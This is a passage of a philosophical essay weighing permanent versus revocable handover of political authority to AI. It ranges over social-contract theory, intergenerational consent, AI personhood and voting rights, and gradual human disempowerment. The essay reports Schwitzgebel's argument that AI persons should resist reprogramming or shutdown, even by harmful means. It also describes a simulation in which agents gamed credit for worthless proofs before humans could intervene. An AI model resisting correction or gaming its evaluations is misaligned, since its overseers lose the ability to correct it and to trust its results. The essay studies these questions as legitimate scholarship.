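But Hobbes's case is weaker for an AI than for a king. The subjects made their agreement with one another, so they could presumably all release one another from it. Hobbes replies that they also gave the sovereignty to the sovereign, so deposing him would take something that is his. A benevolent AI seems to have no such complaint, because it wants to rule only for people's sake. If all ten million voters later wanted the AI gone, a defender of permanent AI rule would have to name someone else with a claim against them, such as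 the digital minds that Adelstein hopes AI rulers would protect.

### Rousseau on promising to obey

Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can never give away its sovereignty. He understood sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, the will of the whole people directed at its common good. A people can transfer the power to carry out its will, but not the will itself. It can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will", because Rousseau thinks it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future.

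He adds that one man's will tends to favour himself, so it could always agree with the general will only by luck. That reason doesn't apply to the benevolent AI, whose makers would have produced the agreement on purpose. The claim about binding the will is also doubtful as it stands. A woman who takes out a mortgage must still pay it in 2040 even if she no longer wants to, because she has given the bank a claim to the money. But somebody has to hold such a claim, and it isn't clear who would hold one against a whole people that had changed its mind.

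Rousseau also argues that a people that promises simply to obey "dissolves itself." Hobbes, too, thought a people could cease to exist in this way, but he and Rousseau disagreed about whether the remaining individuals have a duty to obey. Groups can validly dissolve themselves, as a chess club does when its members vote to close it. But the former members don't then have to take orders forever from a treasurer whom the club appointed on its last evening. If the AI's right to rule came from the will of the people, something else would have to sustain that right once the people no longer existed.

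The best counterexample may be a small country that joins a larger one. Voters in Texas approved its annexation by the United States in 1845, and in 1869 the Supreme Court held that the state could not leave on its own. The voters had given up final authority over Texas with no right to reclaim it. But in return they got a share in final authority over the United States, so they still belonged to a people that governed itself. Citizens under a permanent AI ruler would get no such share, unless they and the AI could somehow form one people.

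Rousseau also allows that a ruler's commands can pass for the general will as long as the people are free to oppose them and don't. If citizens live quietly under an AI for thirty years, their silence is therefore evidence of consent if they could have switched it off, but evidence of very little if they had lost that power.

### Locke and Mill on what people may transfer

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that a legislature may not transfer its lawmaking power, because the people gave it power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Parliament would therefore exceed its authority if it passed the bill without a referendum. But this argument doesn't limit the people themselves, because Locke says they alone can decide who makes their laws.

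Locke's principle that nobody can transfer more power than he has limits what a people can give away. Nobody has an arbitrary power to destroy himself or to take someone else's life or property. People who each lack this power can't create it by voting together, so they can't authorise an AI to kill or rob them as it pleases. They might still be able to authorise a permanent AI ruler that governed by published laws for the public good, since Locke thinks that even absolute power need not be arbitrary. In his example, a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but may not order him to hand over a penny, because the sergeant has his power only to preserve the army.

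Locke objects to absolute rule mainly because subjects have nobody to appeal to when the ruler wrongs them. He describes how such rule might begin with an early people trusting one excellent man, with no security beyond his goodness and wisdom. Custom makes his position sacred, he has "Successors of another Stamp", and the people don't feel safe again until they give lawmaking to an assembly. An AI needn't die, but Adelstein wants AI rulers to revise their values as they reflect, so the AI of 2150 might differ from the one people voted for as much as a king differs from his great-grandfather. Ruth would find this a good reason to vote against the bill. It helps Peter much less, because in the benevolent AI case people have grounds to trust the AI's values.

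In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. Society normally lets people make their own choices out of respect for their freedom. A man who sells himself gives up all his later freedom, so respect for his freedom is no reason to hold him to the sale. A referendum to hand final authority to AI permanently has the same problem. The reason to honour its result is that a people should decide its own affairs, and that can't support a result that stops the people from ever doing so again.

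The comparison with slavery is partly misleading, because under the benevolent AI Marta would still choose her job, her friends and her religion. She would lose only her share in common decisions. Mill's argument is also about whether anyone may enforce the contract, so it doesn't show that a person who is content with his master today is being wronged. Applied to the referendum, Mill's argument suggests that the AI would have the voters' permission to govern until they changed their minds.

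Mill also thought that people who encourage others to rely on them take on obligations that they can't ignore. If digital minds had come to depend on the AI's protection, people might owe them guarantees, or years of notice, before taking power back. Such a delay would be compatible with final authority, as is the slow procedure for removing the constitutional guardian.

### People who never voted

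Even a unanimous vote of adults leaves out children and everyone born later. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another and concluded that it does not. He started from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no say over it after death. He argued that a man has no natural right to make the next occupant of his land pay his debts, and that a generation can't bind the next one either, because it has no more rights than its members have between them. In his view, two generations are related by the law of nature as two independent nations are.

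Jefferson then calculated how long a law could remain valid. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of ages at death, he estimated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that after about 19 years, most of the people who had made a law would be gone, and enforcing it any longer would be force without right. Jefferson said that "even the whole nation itself assembled" could not validly extend a debt beyond this term, and he applied the same limit to constitutions. The historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls much of the letter commonplace, since natural-law writers had long treated the earth as humanity's common stock. Jefferson's step from land to constitutions is harder to accept, because a constitution, unlike land, is something the dead made.

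Suppose a country of ten million adults voted in a referendum to give an AI final authority. If everyone came of age at 20 and died at 80, and the number of births stayed the same, then thirty years later half of all adults would be people who had been too young to vote or not yet born. After sixty years, every voter would be dead, and the AI would be ruling ten million adults who had never agreed to it.

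Jefferson's 19-year limit is somewhat arbitrary. Someone who comes of age the day after a vote has to obey the result for nearly two decades without having had a say, and no society could vote again every day. A more defensible claim is that later people must be able to change what they inherit.

Madison replied that the living inherit what earlier generations built as well as the earth itself, and that they owe a debt for it which they can settle only by carrying out those generations' wishes, in a passage quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*. The law professor Ilan Wurman applies this reply to the US Constitution in the Federalist Society's short video *The Earth Belongs to the Living*. A supporter of permanent handover could similarly argue that people in 2110 should keep to its terms because they will enjoy a world without cancer or war as a result of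 their great-grandparents appointing the AI.

But the people of 2110 never had a chance to decline the benefit, and even if they owe something for it, they don't obviously owe obedience. A doctor whose parents paid for her training may owe them gratitude, or even money, but she needn't let them run her life. The AI could also have cured cancer just as well while people kept a working off switch. Removing the switch added only protection against usurpers and against the misjudgements of people like those of 2110.

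A supporter could stop appealing to debts and say that good results are enough to justify the AI's rule. This is Anna's view, and nothing in Rousseau or Jefferson refutes it. But if good results are enough, the AI would have had the same right to rule if the referendum had gone the other way. Someone who thinks the vote made the AI legitimate still has to explain why it binds people who weren't yet born.

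### Constitutions and other inheritances

Constitutions already bind people who never agreed to them. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so the thirteen smallest, with less than 5% of the population, could block a change that everyone else wanted. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy.

These examples show that entrenchment is a matter of degree, and that some democracies accept a lot of it. But Germany's constitution also provides that it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new one. It makes change difficult but leaves the people able to bring it about. Jefferson's objection would also apply to a constitution that nobody could ever replace, even if it didn't involve AI.

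People can't avoid shaping the lives of those who come after them. Bentham's Bulldog argues that in a world with very many digital minds, people could prevent a handover only by disenfranchising those minds, so refusing would impose a future on them as well. Parents who emigrate similarly choose their child's language and nationality without asking her, but she can still make her own decisions later. Whether digital minds belong to the people who should decide is a separate question. If they do, they have a claim to a share in the decision, and a permanent AI ruler could deny them that share as easily as it denied humans theirs.

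The contrast between shaping people's choices and ending them is not a reason to refuse a handover if refusing would also end those choices. Suppose the likely alternative to an unstoppable AI were extinction, or a dictator who would use obedient AIs to stay in power forever. Concern for later people's choices would then favour the AI, and Peter might vote for it for that reason.

Adelstein also doubts that people have an inalienable right to make decisions they barely understand and that affect enormous numbers of others. The argument against permanent transfer doesn't require such a right, since voters can delegate these decisions for as long as they like and still keep the power to take them back.

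### Does the principle entrench itself?

Suppose that instead of handing over authority, the country adds an unamendable clause to its constitution saying that no AI may ever rule irrevocably. If every citizen in 2150 wants a permanent handover, a rule meant to protect the people's final authority will override their decision on perhaps the most important question they will ever face. If the clause was adopted in 2030, then by Jefferson's reckoning it should have expired more than a century earlier. The clause might also be hard to enforce, since Adelstein thinks that humans could remain the main decision-makers forever only with a very high level of top-down coordination.

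The clause takes much less from later people than a handover would. The citizens of 2150 could still appoint the AI and follow all its recommendations for a thousand years, while citizens under a permanent AI ruler would lose every option the AI rejected. But the one option the clause removes is the one the citizens of 2150 all want.

Peter can avoid the contradiction by separating the law against permanent handover from the moral claim behind it. The law should be open to amendment like any other. The moral claim is that no vote can give an AI a right to rule people who had no part in the vote and can't end the AI's rule. This is like the claim that parents have no right to sell their children. No earlier generation imposed that claim on later ones, and rejecting it doesn't give parents the right. If the citizens of 2150 hand over their authority anyway, the AI may have their permission,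 but their grandchildren will have a right to withdraw it.

The grandchildren might have no means of using that right, however, so the principle also needs a duty for each generation to leave the next able to choose who governs it. Living people owe this duty to later generations, so even a unanimous vote can't cancel it. The duty will sometimes stop a whole generation from doing what it wants, and a critic may reasonably count that against it. But it leaves each generation free to change everything except its successors' ability to do the same, and it allows an exception when refusing a handover would leave those successors with even less choice.

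Some writers who favour relying heavily on AIs recommend something similar. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes that AIs deal with the dangers of powerful AI while humans keep control of longer-run questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. It also recommends preserving "option value", the benefit of being able to choose later. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions in the meantime, because it is likely enough that AIs would hand decisions back. Anna could accept this advice while she is unsure about the AI, but the benefit of keeping the option shrinks as her confidence grows. Peter's duty doesn't weaken with confidence, because it rests on later people's claim to make the choice themselves.

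### Three kinds of mandate

Under a revocable mandate, an AI governs until people dismiss it. An expiring mandate ends on a fixed date unless people renew it. After a permanent transfer, the AI keeps governing no matter what people later decide.

| Mandate | If people do nothing | What consent can authorise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable | The AI stays | Rule for as long as people are free to object and don't | Obstacles to dismissal can keep an unwanted AI in office |
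| Expiring | The AI's authority ends | Rule for a fixed term | A deadlock can remove an AI that most people want |
| Permanent | The AI stays | For Hobbes, rule without end; on Mill's reasoning, rule until the voters change their minds | Later people never agreed and can't undo it |

Jefferson preferred laws that expire. He argued that a power of repeal would leave people just as free only if the majority could always get its way fairly, and that in practice representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them. If the law required a 60% vote to dismiss an AI, the AI could stay in office with 59% of voters against it, whereas the same voters could end an expiring mandate by refusing to renew it. Rousseau's inference that silence means consent therefore holds only to the extent that people can object effectively. If a modest number of citizens could trigger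 a recall vote, and a simple majority could win it, a revocable mandate would come close to an expiring one.

An expiring mandate has the opposite problem. If voters deadlocked over the terms of renewal, the country might suddenly lose the system that runs its hospitals, and fear of this could push them to renew a mandate they disliked. The law could reduce the danger by letting the AI continue under human instructions for, say, two years while people arranged a replacement. If people come of age at 20 and die at 80, about 13% of adults will have joined the electorate since the vote by the end of an 8-year term, and about 32% by the end of Jefferson's 19 years. A shorter term leaves fewer adults under a mandate they never voted on, but it also means more frequent campaigns and more chances to rig the vote.

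Supporters of a permanent transfer could improve it by requiring three referendums, twenty years apart, with a majority in favour each time. This would prevent a country from giving up its authority in a passing mood, and it would give a vote to people who came of age during those forty years. But people who came of age after the last vote would still have no say.

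## Whether an AI can hold office or belong to the people

The arguments against a permanent transfer of authority apply equally to a human recipient. Rousseau and Locke wrote about kings, and the duty to leave later generations able to choose who governs them forbids an irremovable dynasty as well as an irremovable AI. Other objections are about the AI itself. Nobody can punish an AI in the usual sense, it may be unable to give reasons that citizens can assess, it doesn't live under the laws it makes, and its mind may be too different from theirs. These objections support a standing principle only if they would still apply to the benevolent AI. They are too broad if they would also disqualify human institutions that nearly everyone accepts.

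### Accountability

Suppose a finance minister takes bribes. Reporters expose her, a committee of parliament questions her, the prime minister dismisses her and a court sends her to prison. Parliament could question and dismiss an AI finance minister too, but prison would not be a hardship for it. It can seem wrong to give power to something that can never suffer for misusing it.

Other means could achieve much of what punishment does. Retraining might stop an AI from repeating an offence more reliably than prison stops a minister. Deterrence is harder. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals for a society that includes conscious AIs, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that personal punishment may not deter minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Deleting one copy of an AI might matter little to a thousand others working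 on the same project. They suggest that the law might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it. Courts already do something similar with companies, which cannot be imprisoned.

Punishment also expresses blame, and only something that can deserve blame is a fit target for it. Salmi (2022), in *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, argues that people hold only conscious beings morally responsible, and that they fear an AI without a conscience because it might resemble a psychopath. This argument may exclude present systems, but it wouldn't exclude an AI that felt guilt.

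Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanction. A central bank, for example, publishes its minutes, its governor testifies to the legislature, and politicians choose the next governor. Each check can make up for weakness in another, as when politicians replace a governor who explains himself badly. Rost argues that all three checks would fail together if an AI were far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers being able to tell whether the AI has done well. He thinks technical progress might solve part of this problem. The problem comes from the gap in ability, so a human with the same advantage would be as hard to oversee.

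Accountability is a sensible condition for anyone who holds an office, including an AI president. But it can't explain why the people should have final authority, because whoever has final authority answers to nobody. If voters elect a disastrous government, no one can dismiss or fine the electorate. A defender of the principle could reply that voters have to live with the results of their mistakes. That reply bases their authority on sharing a life under the laws, rather than on being accountable to anyone.

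### Reasons that citizens can assess

Many democratic theorists think official decisions must meet a condition of publicity. An official must have reasons that connect the law to the facts of the particular case, and the people affected must be able to learn those reasons. Suppose the tax AI fines Marta because her accounts resemble those of bakers who cheated. The fine then depends on what other bakers did. If neither she nor the tax office can find out which resemblances mattered, she also has nothing to contest on appeal.

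Decisions by AI systems that learn from patterns in data often fail the publicity condition, but so do some human decisions that people accept. A police officer who recognises a suspect usually can't say how. English and American juries can convict without giving reasons. Voters choose in secret and owe nobody an explanation, so publicity, like accountability, can't be what entitles them to final authority.

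A more reasonable version of the condition would require the tax office to explain publicly why it uses the AI and to send appeals to someone who can give reasons. The office could then let an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow choose which accounts to check, as long as it didn't also decide Marta's appeal. An AI that gave honest reasons she could follow might decide the appeal. An appeal decision would fail the condition only if nobody could follow the reasoning behind it, whether a person or an AI made it.

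### Living under the laws

Locke wanted lawmakers to go home after each session and live under the laws they had made, because this would give them a reason to make good ones. An AI would not live under those laws as people do, since it doesn't grow old or have children to send to school. Salmi points out that a computer needs electricity rather than food and has no evolved urge to reproduce. Rost draws a related objection from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate law comes from discussion among free and equal citizens. On this view, an AI may lack legitimacy even if it gives excellent reasons, because it takes no part in the community that discusses the law.

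Human rulers have often been outsiders too. All-male parliaments made the laws on childbirth for centuries, and colonial governors ruled countries they would soon leave. Most people now think both arrangements were unjust, so the objection to rule by outsiders has some force. The usual remedy, though, was to give the people who lived under the laws a share in making them, without barring men from voting on matters such as maternity care.

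The benevolent AI would probably know better than the villagers what closing their school would do to them. But it would have no stake in the result, and Peter can say that the decision belongs to the people who do. AIs might come to have a stake, though. An AI that taught in the village, owned a house there and lost its job when the school closed would have a greater stake than a citizen at the other end of the country. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people may be more closely tied to AIs who advise and work with them than to human strangers on the other side of the globe.

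The objection that an AI would make laws from the outside can also count against human rule. A human parliament would be in the same position if it made a law about when a company may copy, alter or delete an AI, because that law would govern the lives of AIs, if they have lives, and not of humans.

### Comparable minds

Rost argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls's public reasons, Pettit's popular control and Raz's test of a ruler's record all require citizens to understand their rulers well enough to judge them, which a superintelligence could make impossible. Rost leaves open whether such an AI could rule legitimately, but concludes that philosophers would need new theories to explain how.

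He considers the objection that he has rigged the result by holding a superhuman ruler to standards that philosophers wrote for human rulers. He replies that existing institutions meet these standards to varying degrees. Central banks largely meet the standard of accountability, while emergency powers strain the requirement that people can correct whoever governs them. This shows that the standards can tell good human institutions from bad ones, but not that they are right for a ruler with a very different mind, which a supporter of handover would dispute.

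An AI with an ordinary human intellect would satisfy the assumption of comparable minds, and a surgically enhanced human might not, so this assumption isn't about being human either. People also accept some relationships in which it doesn't hold. Parents and the state rightly make decisions for small children who can't assess their reasons. Rost finds a possible model in theories of government as a trust, which require a ruler to act in the interests of the ruled but don't require the ruled to have chosen the ruler. But the trust must be revocable, and the ruled must be able to judge how the ruler performs. Children usually become able to do this as they grow up, while people might fall further behind a superintelligence every year.

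Dahl argued against rule by guardians, people chosen for superior knowledge, on the grounds that no group of humans had shown the knowledge and virtue the job would need. Rost points out that a superintelligence might meet the demand for knowledge, so opponents of guardianship would need another argument. A benevolent one would also meet the demand for virtue.

The theories on Rost's list require the ruled to understand their rulers, and give less weight to whether the rulers understand the ruled. A superintelligence could easily follow a human parliament's reasons and notice its mistakes, so human rule over AIs would meet this requirement better than AI rule over humans. But if some AIs are persons, they could understand their human rulers perfectly and still complain that they had no vote, since understanding a law does not replace having a say in it.

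### Should anyone make obedient persons?

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as people and many animals do. Nobody knows whether any AI has moral status, or how to find out. If some AIs have moral status like that of humans, permanent human authority over them means ruling them without giving them a say, which supporters of democracy object to when it is done to people. Under Kolodny's idea of equality, AIs that are persons would have the same complaint.

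The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the wrong would begin with the AI's design, before anyone gave it an order. *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) discusses Klara, the robot companion who narrates a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro. Klara has humanlike intelligence and feelings, and her makers designed her to want nothing more than the good of the girl she serves. She would gladly die to make the girl's life slightly better. She is content, and no one in the story is worse off because of her devotion. Schwitzgebel still calls her creation an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence to understand her own worth but not the capacity to feel it.

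He defends a rule that any AI with humanlike moral status should have an appropriate sense of its own value. One of his arguments is that everyone should recognise the worth of other persons, and it would be odd to make an exception for oneself. He also appeals to ordinary cases. A soldier may admirably throw himself on a grenade to save a child's life, but doing so to save the child's left hand would be a mistake. A person who washes dishes for a living because the job suits them can respect themselves, and will leave if conditions turn bad.

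A robot that washed dishes on those terms would be neither safe nor aligned as Schwitzgebel uses the words. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. He concludes that AIs with humanlike moral status should not be safe and aligned, because they should be able to reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression, and safe and aligned AIs can't do either. He thinks AIs with that status should be inclined to resist people who try to reprogram them or shut them down, even by harmful means if the situation warrants it.

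This conflicts directly with corrigibility, but less directly with human final authority. Citizens can dismiss a human president without being able to kill her or rewrite her character, and they could in principle have final authority over an AI president on the same terms. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving saved states of early AIs so that people could compensate them later for restrictions imposed for safety. If people paused and saved an AI, it might lose years, but not necessarily its life. A self-respecting AI might accept dismissal under fair laws, as a defeated politician does, but it would have much less reason to accept it from a people who gave it no rights.

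Schwitzgebel's argument isn't a reason for handover either. If the benevolent AI were a person that engineers had designed to care only about human welfare, it would be in Klara's position while running a country, and its power wouldn't give it a sense of its own worth.

His own solution is not to build such AIs. People can have obedient machines as long as they know that the machines aren't persons. He doesn't expect anyone to settle within twenty years whether such machines are persons, so he opposes building AIs whose moral status is in doubt. He would allow an exception if one safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity. The philosopher Pruss (2026) goes further, arguing that people make artefacts to serve their own purposes, and that making a person for this reason treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for the AI to live its own free life. A critic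 could answer that parents also have purposes for having a child. This answer works less well against Pruss's complaint about design, since parents don't choose their child's basic aims as an engineer might choose an AI's.

Bostrom and Shulman disagree with both. They think it isn't generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, provided it is likely to approve of having been created. Schwitzgebel doubts that approval is enough. He imagines parents who decide to have a child, give it a happy life, and then painlessly kill it when it is nine. The child might prefer nine years of life to none, but the parents would still have done wrong. Bostrom and Shulman accept part of this worry, warning that a very compliant AI might copy itself to meet demand for its labour until it had formed a huge exploited underclass whose members all consented.

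If Schwitzgebel is right, people can avoid creating AI persons and so keep the principle without wronging any. They would have to give up some very useful machines, including any that might be persons. The ban would have to come before AI persons existed, because after that people would have to decide what share in government those AIs were due.

### Who belongs to the people

Political theorists have two main tests for who belongs to the people. One includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the other includes everyone subject to the law. Both need extra conditions when applied to an AI.

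Read literally, the test of affected interests would include trees and viruses, which can do well or badly in a sense, and perhaps any AI that pursues a goal. Its supporters presumably mean interests that matter to the one who has them, which may require conscious experience. An AI that could suffer would then qualify, but so would dogs and infants, who can't take part in politics. The test therefore seems to need a second condition, that members can understand and make choices.

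The test of subjection to law has the opposite problem. If legal personhood is enough, a parliament could qualify any AI by statute, and New Zealand has already made a river a legal person. A stricter version includes only those who can understand and obey the law. The strictest, which builds on Raz's account of law as claiming authority, also requires members to be able to judge whether that claim is justified. An AI might meet all these conditions yet feel nothing, and so have no welfare for the law to harm.

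The most plausible view combines the two, so a member must both have interests of its own that matter and be capable of political judgement. Present AIs may fail either condition, but nobody can rule out that future ones will meet both. If they do, they will have as good a claim to membership as many humans who already vote.

The arguments from self-government and freedom give final authority to the people, but they don't restrict the people to human beings. If AI persons joined the people, the people would keep final authority while humans as a group might lose it. Peter would therefore need a separate argument for a human monopoly. Shulman and Bostrom consider two. Humans might be entitled to a larger share because they had the power to insist on it when the agreement was made, which is close to the view that might makes right. Or they might be entitled to favour their own kind, as states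 favour their own citizens over foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend racial oppression. The same reasoning would also favour AIs who already belonged to the community.

Bentham's Bulldog uses the case for including AIs to defend handover. He argues that handover need not break with liberal government, because one promising way to bring it about is to give digital minds economic and political rights. There could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, without anyone having voted to abolish democracy.

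Unlike the bill to remove the off switch, this route would leave every government open to dismissal. Humans would be roughly in the position of Texans after 1845, who made up about 1% of the American population and had a share in the final say. But Texans could find allies, because other Americans disagreed with one another about so much. Salmi, who imagines AIs as voters and representatives in a democracy, hopes that some AIs might likewise find it useful to ally with humans. He also argues that AIs would have to hold reasonably steady opinions, because nobody would trust a partner that could reprogram its views overnight. Both hopes depend on the AIs being different from one another, and copies of one AI would not be.

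### Ten million copies

Suppose a country has a million human voters and one AI citizen, and everyone has one vote. The AI can copy itself, and each copy is a conscious adult with a citizen's abilities. If the number of copies doubled every hour, there would be more than ten million within a day. Ten million copies would have 91% of the votes. If humans split 55% to 45% in an ordinary election, the losing side would need only 100,001 copies to win, so whoever paid for the copies could choose the government.

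Humans could lose a great deal even if the copies weren't selfish. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A fair-minded majority might conclude that it should spend the energy on the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to control welfare payments and the system of property rights.

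Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. The online reply *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that their propositions are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its concepts don't fit. The possibility of mass-produced minds gives this complaint some support, since giving each person one vote is fair only if nobody can create voters at will.

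The table shows what would happen under different rules if all ten million copies voted together.

| Rule | Copies' share of the vote | Human majorities the copies could outvote |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 91% | Any, even a unanimous one |
| One vote per lineage | About 0.0001% | None, though they could break a tie |
| AI bloc capped at 20% | 20% | Any below 62.5% |
| Rights without a vote | 0% | None |

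### What each rule costs

Giving each lineage, meaning an AI and all its copies, a single vote seems fair while the copies are identical. But after twenty years in different jobs and towns, ten million copies might disagree about everything and still share one vote. The rule would also reward anyone who trained two million slightly different AIs instead of copying one, and officials would have to decide how different an AI must be to start a new lineage.

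Shulman and Bostrom suggest a variant in which anyone who makes copies of themselves must share their own vote with the copies. They test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If humans could duplicate themselves exactly, they argue, countries would probably change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". This answers the charge of prejudice well, but it is less comforting to a copy that never chose to exist and has a ten-millionth of a vote because its original made so many copies.

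Capping the AIs' share at 20% gives the copies the weight of 250,000 human votes, so one human vote counts as much as the votes of forty copies. No democrat would accept that ratio between two groups of humans. Even with the cap, the AI could decide any question on which humans were fairly evenly divided. If the whole electorate could change the cap by a simple majority, the copies would need only a little over 375,000 human allies to raise it. Humans would keep final authority only if they alone could change the cap, and the AI citizens would then hold their votes by human permission.

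A country could keep equal votes and limit new voters instead. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a world in which people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely ration births. If AIs could add no more than 1% to the electorate each year, and the number of human voters stayed the same, AIs could reach a majority after about 70 years. The limit would give people time to adjust, but it would only postpone the result. Making each copy wait eighteen years to vote, as humans do, would require deciding whether to count calendar years or the years the copy experiences. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds might run thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would live through eighteen years in under a week.

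Giving AIs rights but no vote would protect them from cruelty and deletion, and perhaps let them own property and go to court, while humans kept final authority. Adelstein points out that countries already deny children the vote and few people object. But children grow up, and many foreign residents can become citizens or go home. AI persons would never qualify, however long they lived in the country or however well they understood its laws. They would also depend on human goodwill for their rights, and republicans object to the same dependence when a kind AI rules humans. The rule does no harm if AIs aren't persons, so its supporters need proof of whether AIs have moral status, which Schwitzgebel doubts anyone will have soon.

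Shulman and Bostrom would rather reach a compromise before large populations of digital minds exist. They argue that if digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%, the result would be almost as good for the digital minds as having everything. For humans it might be at least 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be so much larger than today's wealth. It would be hard to make a huge majority keep this bargain. One proposal is to fill the electorate with contented digital minds who want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to genetically engineering children to respect their parents' privileges, and recognise that many people would object to that. On Schwitzgebel's view, it would be wrong to design voters who never questioned the bargain, and their ten million votes would reflect only what the designers had wanted.

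## Whether people can keep final authority in practice

An argument that people should keep final authority over AI is of little use if they have no way to keep it. Most philosophers accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If companies, armies and ministries are going to hand their decisions to AIs however people vote, Peter is defending an authority that will soon have no effect, and a critic can fairly call his principle empty.

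For this objection to work, the critic has to show that keeping authority is impossible, not just difficult or expensive. It also matters which AIs the claim covers. People might be unable to keep authority over any AI that does most of a country's work, or only over a superintelligence. In either case, they might still be able to avoid building that AI or relying on it so heavily.

### When institutions stop needing people

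People could lose final authority without any AI seizing it or any parliament voting to give it away. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers who will follow orders and a public that mostly obeys the law without coercion, so it has a strong reason not to treat them too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

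Suppose AIs take over most of the work in Marta's country. The government gets most of its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies, so it no longer loses money when the schools get worse. AIs run the police and the army, so a president who wants to cancel an election needn't worry that they will refuse to help, unless their makers built them to refuse. Ministers ask an AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Each change saved money or lives, and elections still take place, but the government could now ignore the voters with very little consequence to itself.

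Kulveit and colleagues find a precedent in "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need little from their citizens. These states tend to be less responsive to the public and can use their wealth to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil in 1969. This suggests that people can keep their power if they secure it before the money arrives.

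The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest that governments at least measure it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend unsupervised.

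Their account also answers Susan Calvin's claim, in Asimov's story, that markets and wars had always decided people's future. Nobody steered the markets and wars, but people did the trading and fighting, and they could stop. A regime fell if its soldiers went home. If AIs did this work, people could lose the power to stop it, even if they had never controlled their future in any larger sense.

Society could drift away from what people want even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. A supporter of handover could therefore use the argument too. If the danger comes from thousands of companies and governments competing, a single benevolent AI with authority over them all could end it. But it could do so under a mandate that people were able to withdraw, so the argument gives Anna a reason to appoint the AI and no new reason to remove the switch.

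*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash or mass unemployment might interrupt that progress, and people might then notice what they were losing while they could still act. Acting would be much harder if hospitals already ran on AI.

### Speed and competition

In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes how a chief executive could stop making the important decisions even if she wants to keep making them. Her competitors use AIs that decide faster and better than people can, so she gets one too. It does what she wants, by methods she can't follow, and its advice repeatedly turns out well. Eventually all she does is click "yes, go ahead".

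Competition can produce this result even if no company changes its mind. Suppose companies that insist on human review have 90% of a market and grow by 2% a year, while those that let AIs decide have 10% and grow by 12%. After 24 years the second group has most of the market. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks something like this has been happening for decades. He says that organisations which bet on the future of machines have done best, and end up giving more and more of themselves to it.

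Speed adds to the pressure because human review takes time. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for worthless proofs, and others copied it. Some agents complained, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest had collapsed about half an hour after the first agent's discovery, and the humans read the complaints only afterwards. They had kept every formal power to intervene and could have made the agents wait for approval at certain points, but a company that did this would be slower than one that didn't.

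Governments often solve this kind of problem with a rule that binds everyone. Lorry drivers in the European Union must rest after a set number of hours, and no haulage company loses business by obeying, because its competitors must obey too. A law requiring human review of certain AI decisions could work the same way within one country. Ruxandra Teslo, in remarks Mowshowitz also quotes, says some people who build AI in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. They would presumably welcome a rule that applied to all of them.

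Countries have no common legislature to pass such a rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect a country that relies on human judgement in defence or economic planning to fall behind those that don't. Landemore and Tang's stag hunt suggests that countries could still restrain themselves if each were confident that the others would. That confidence depends on whether outsiders can check what happens inside the companies and the models.

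### How well oversight works

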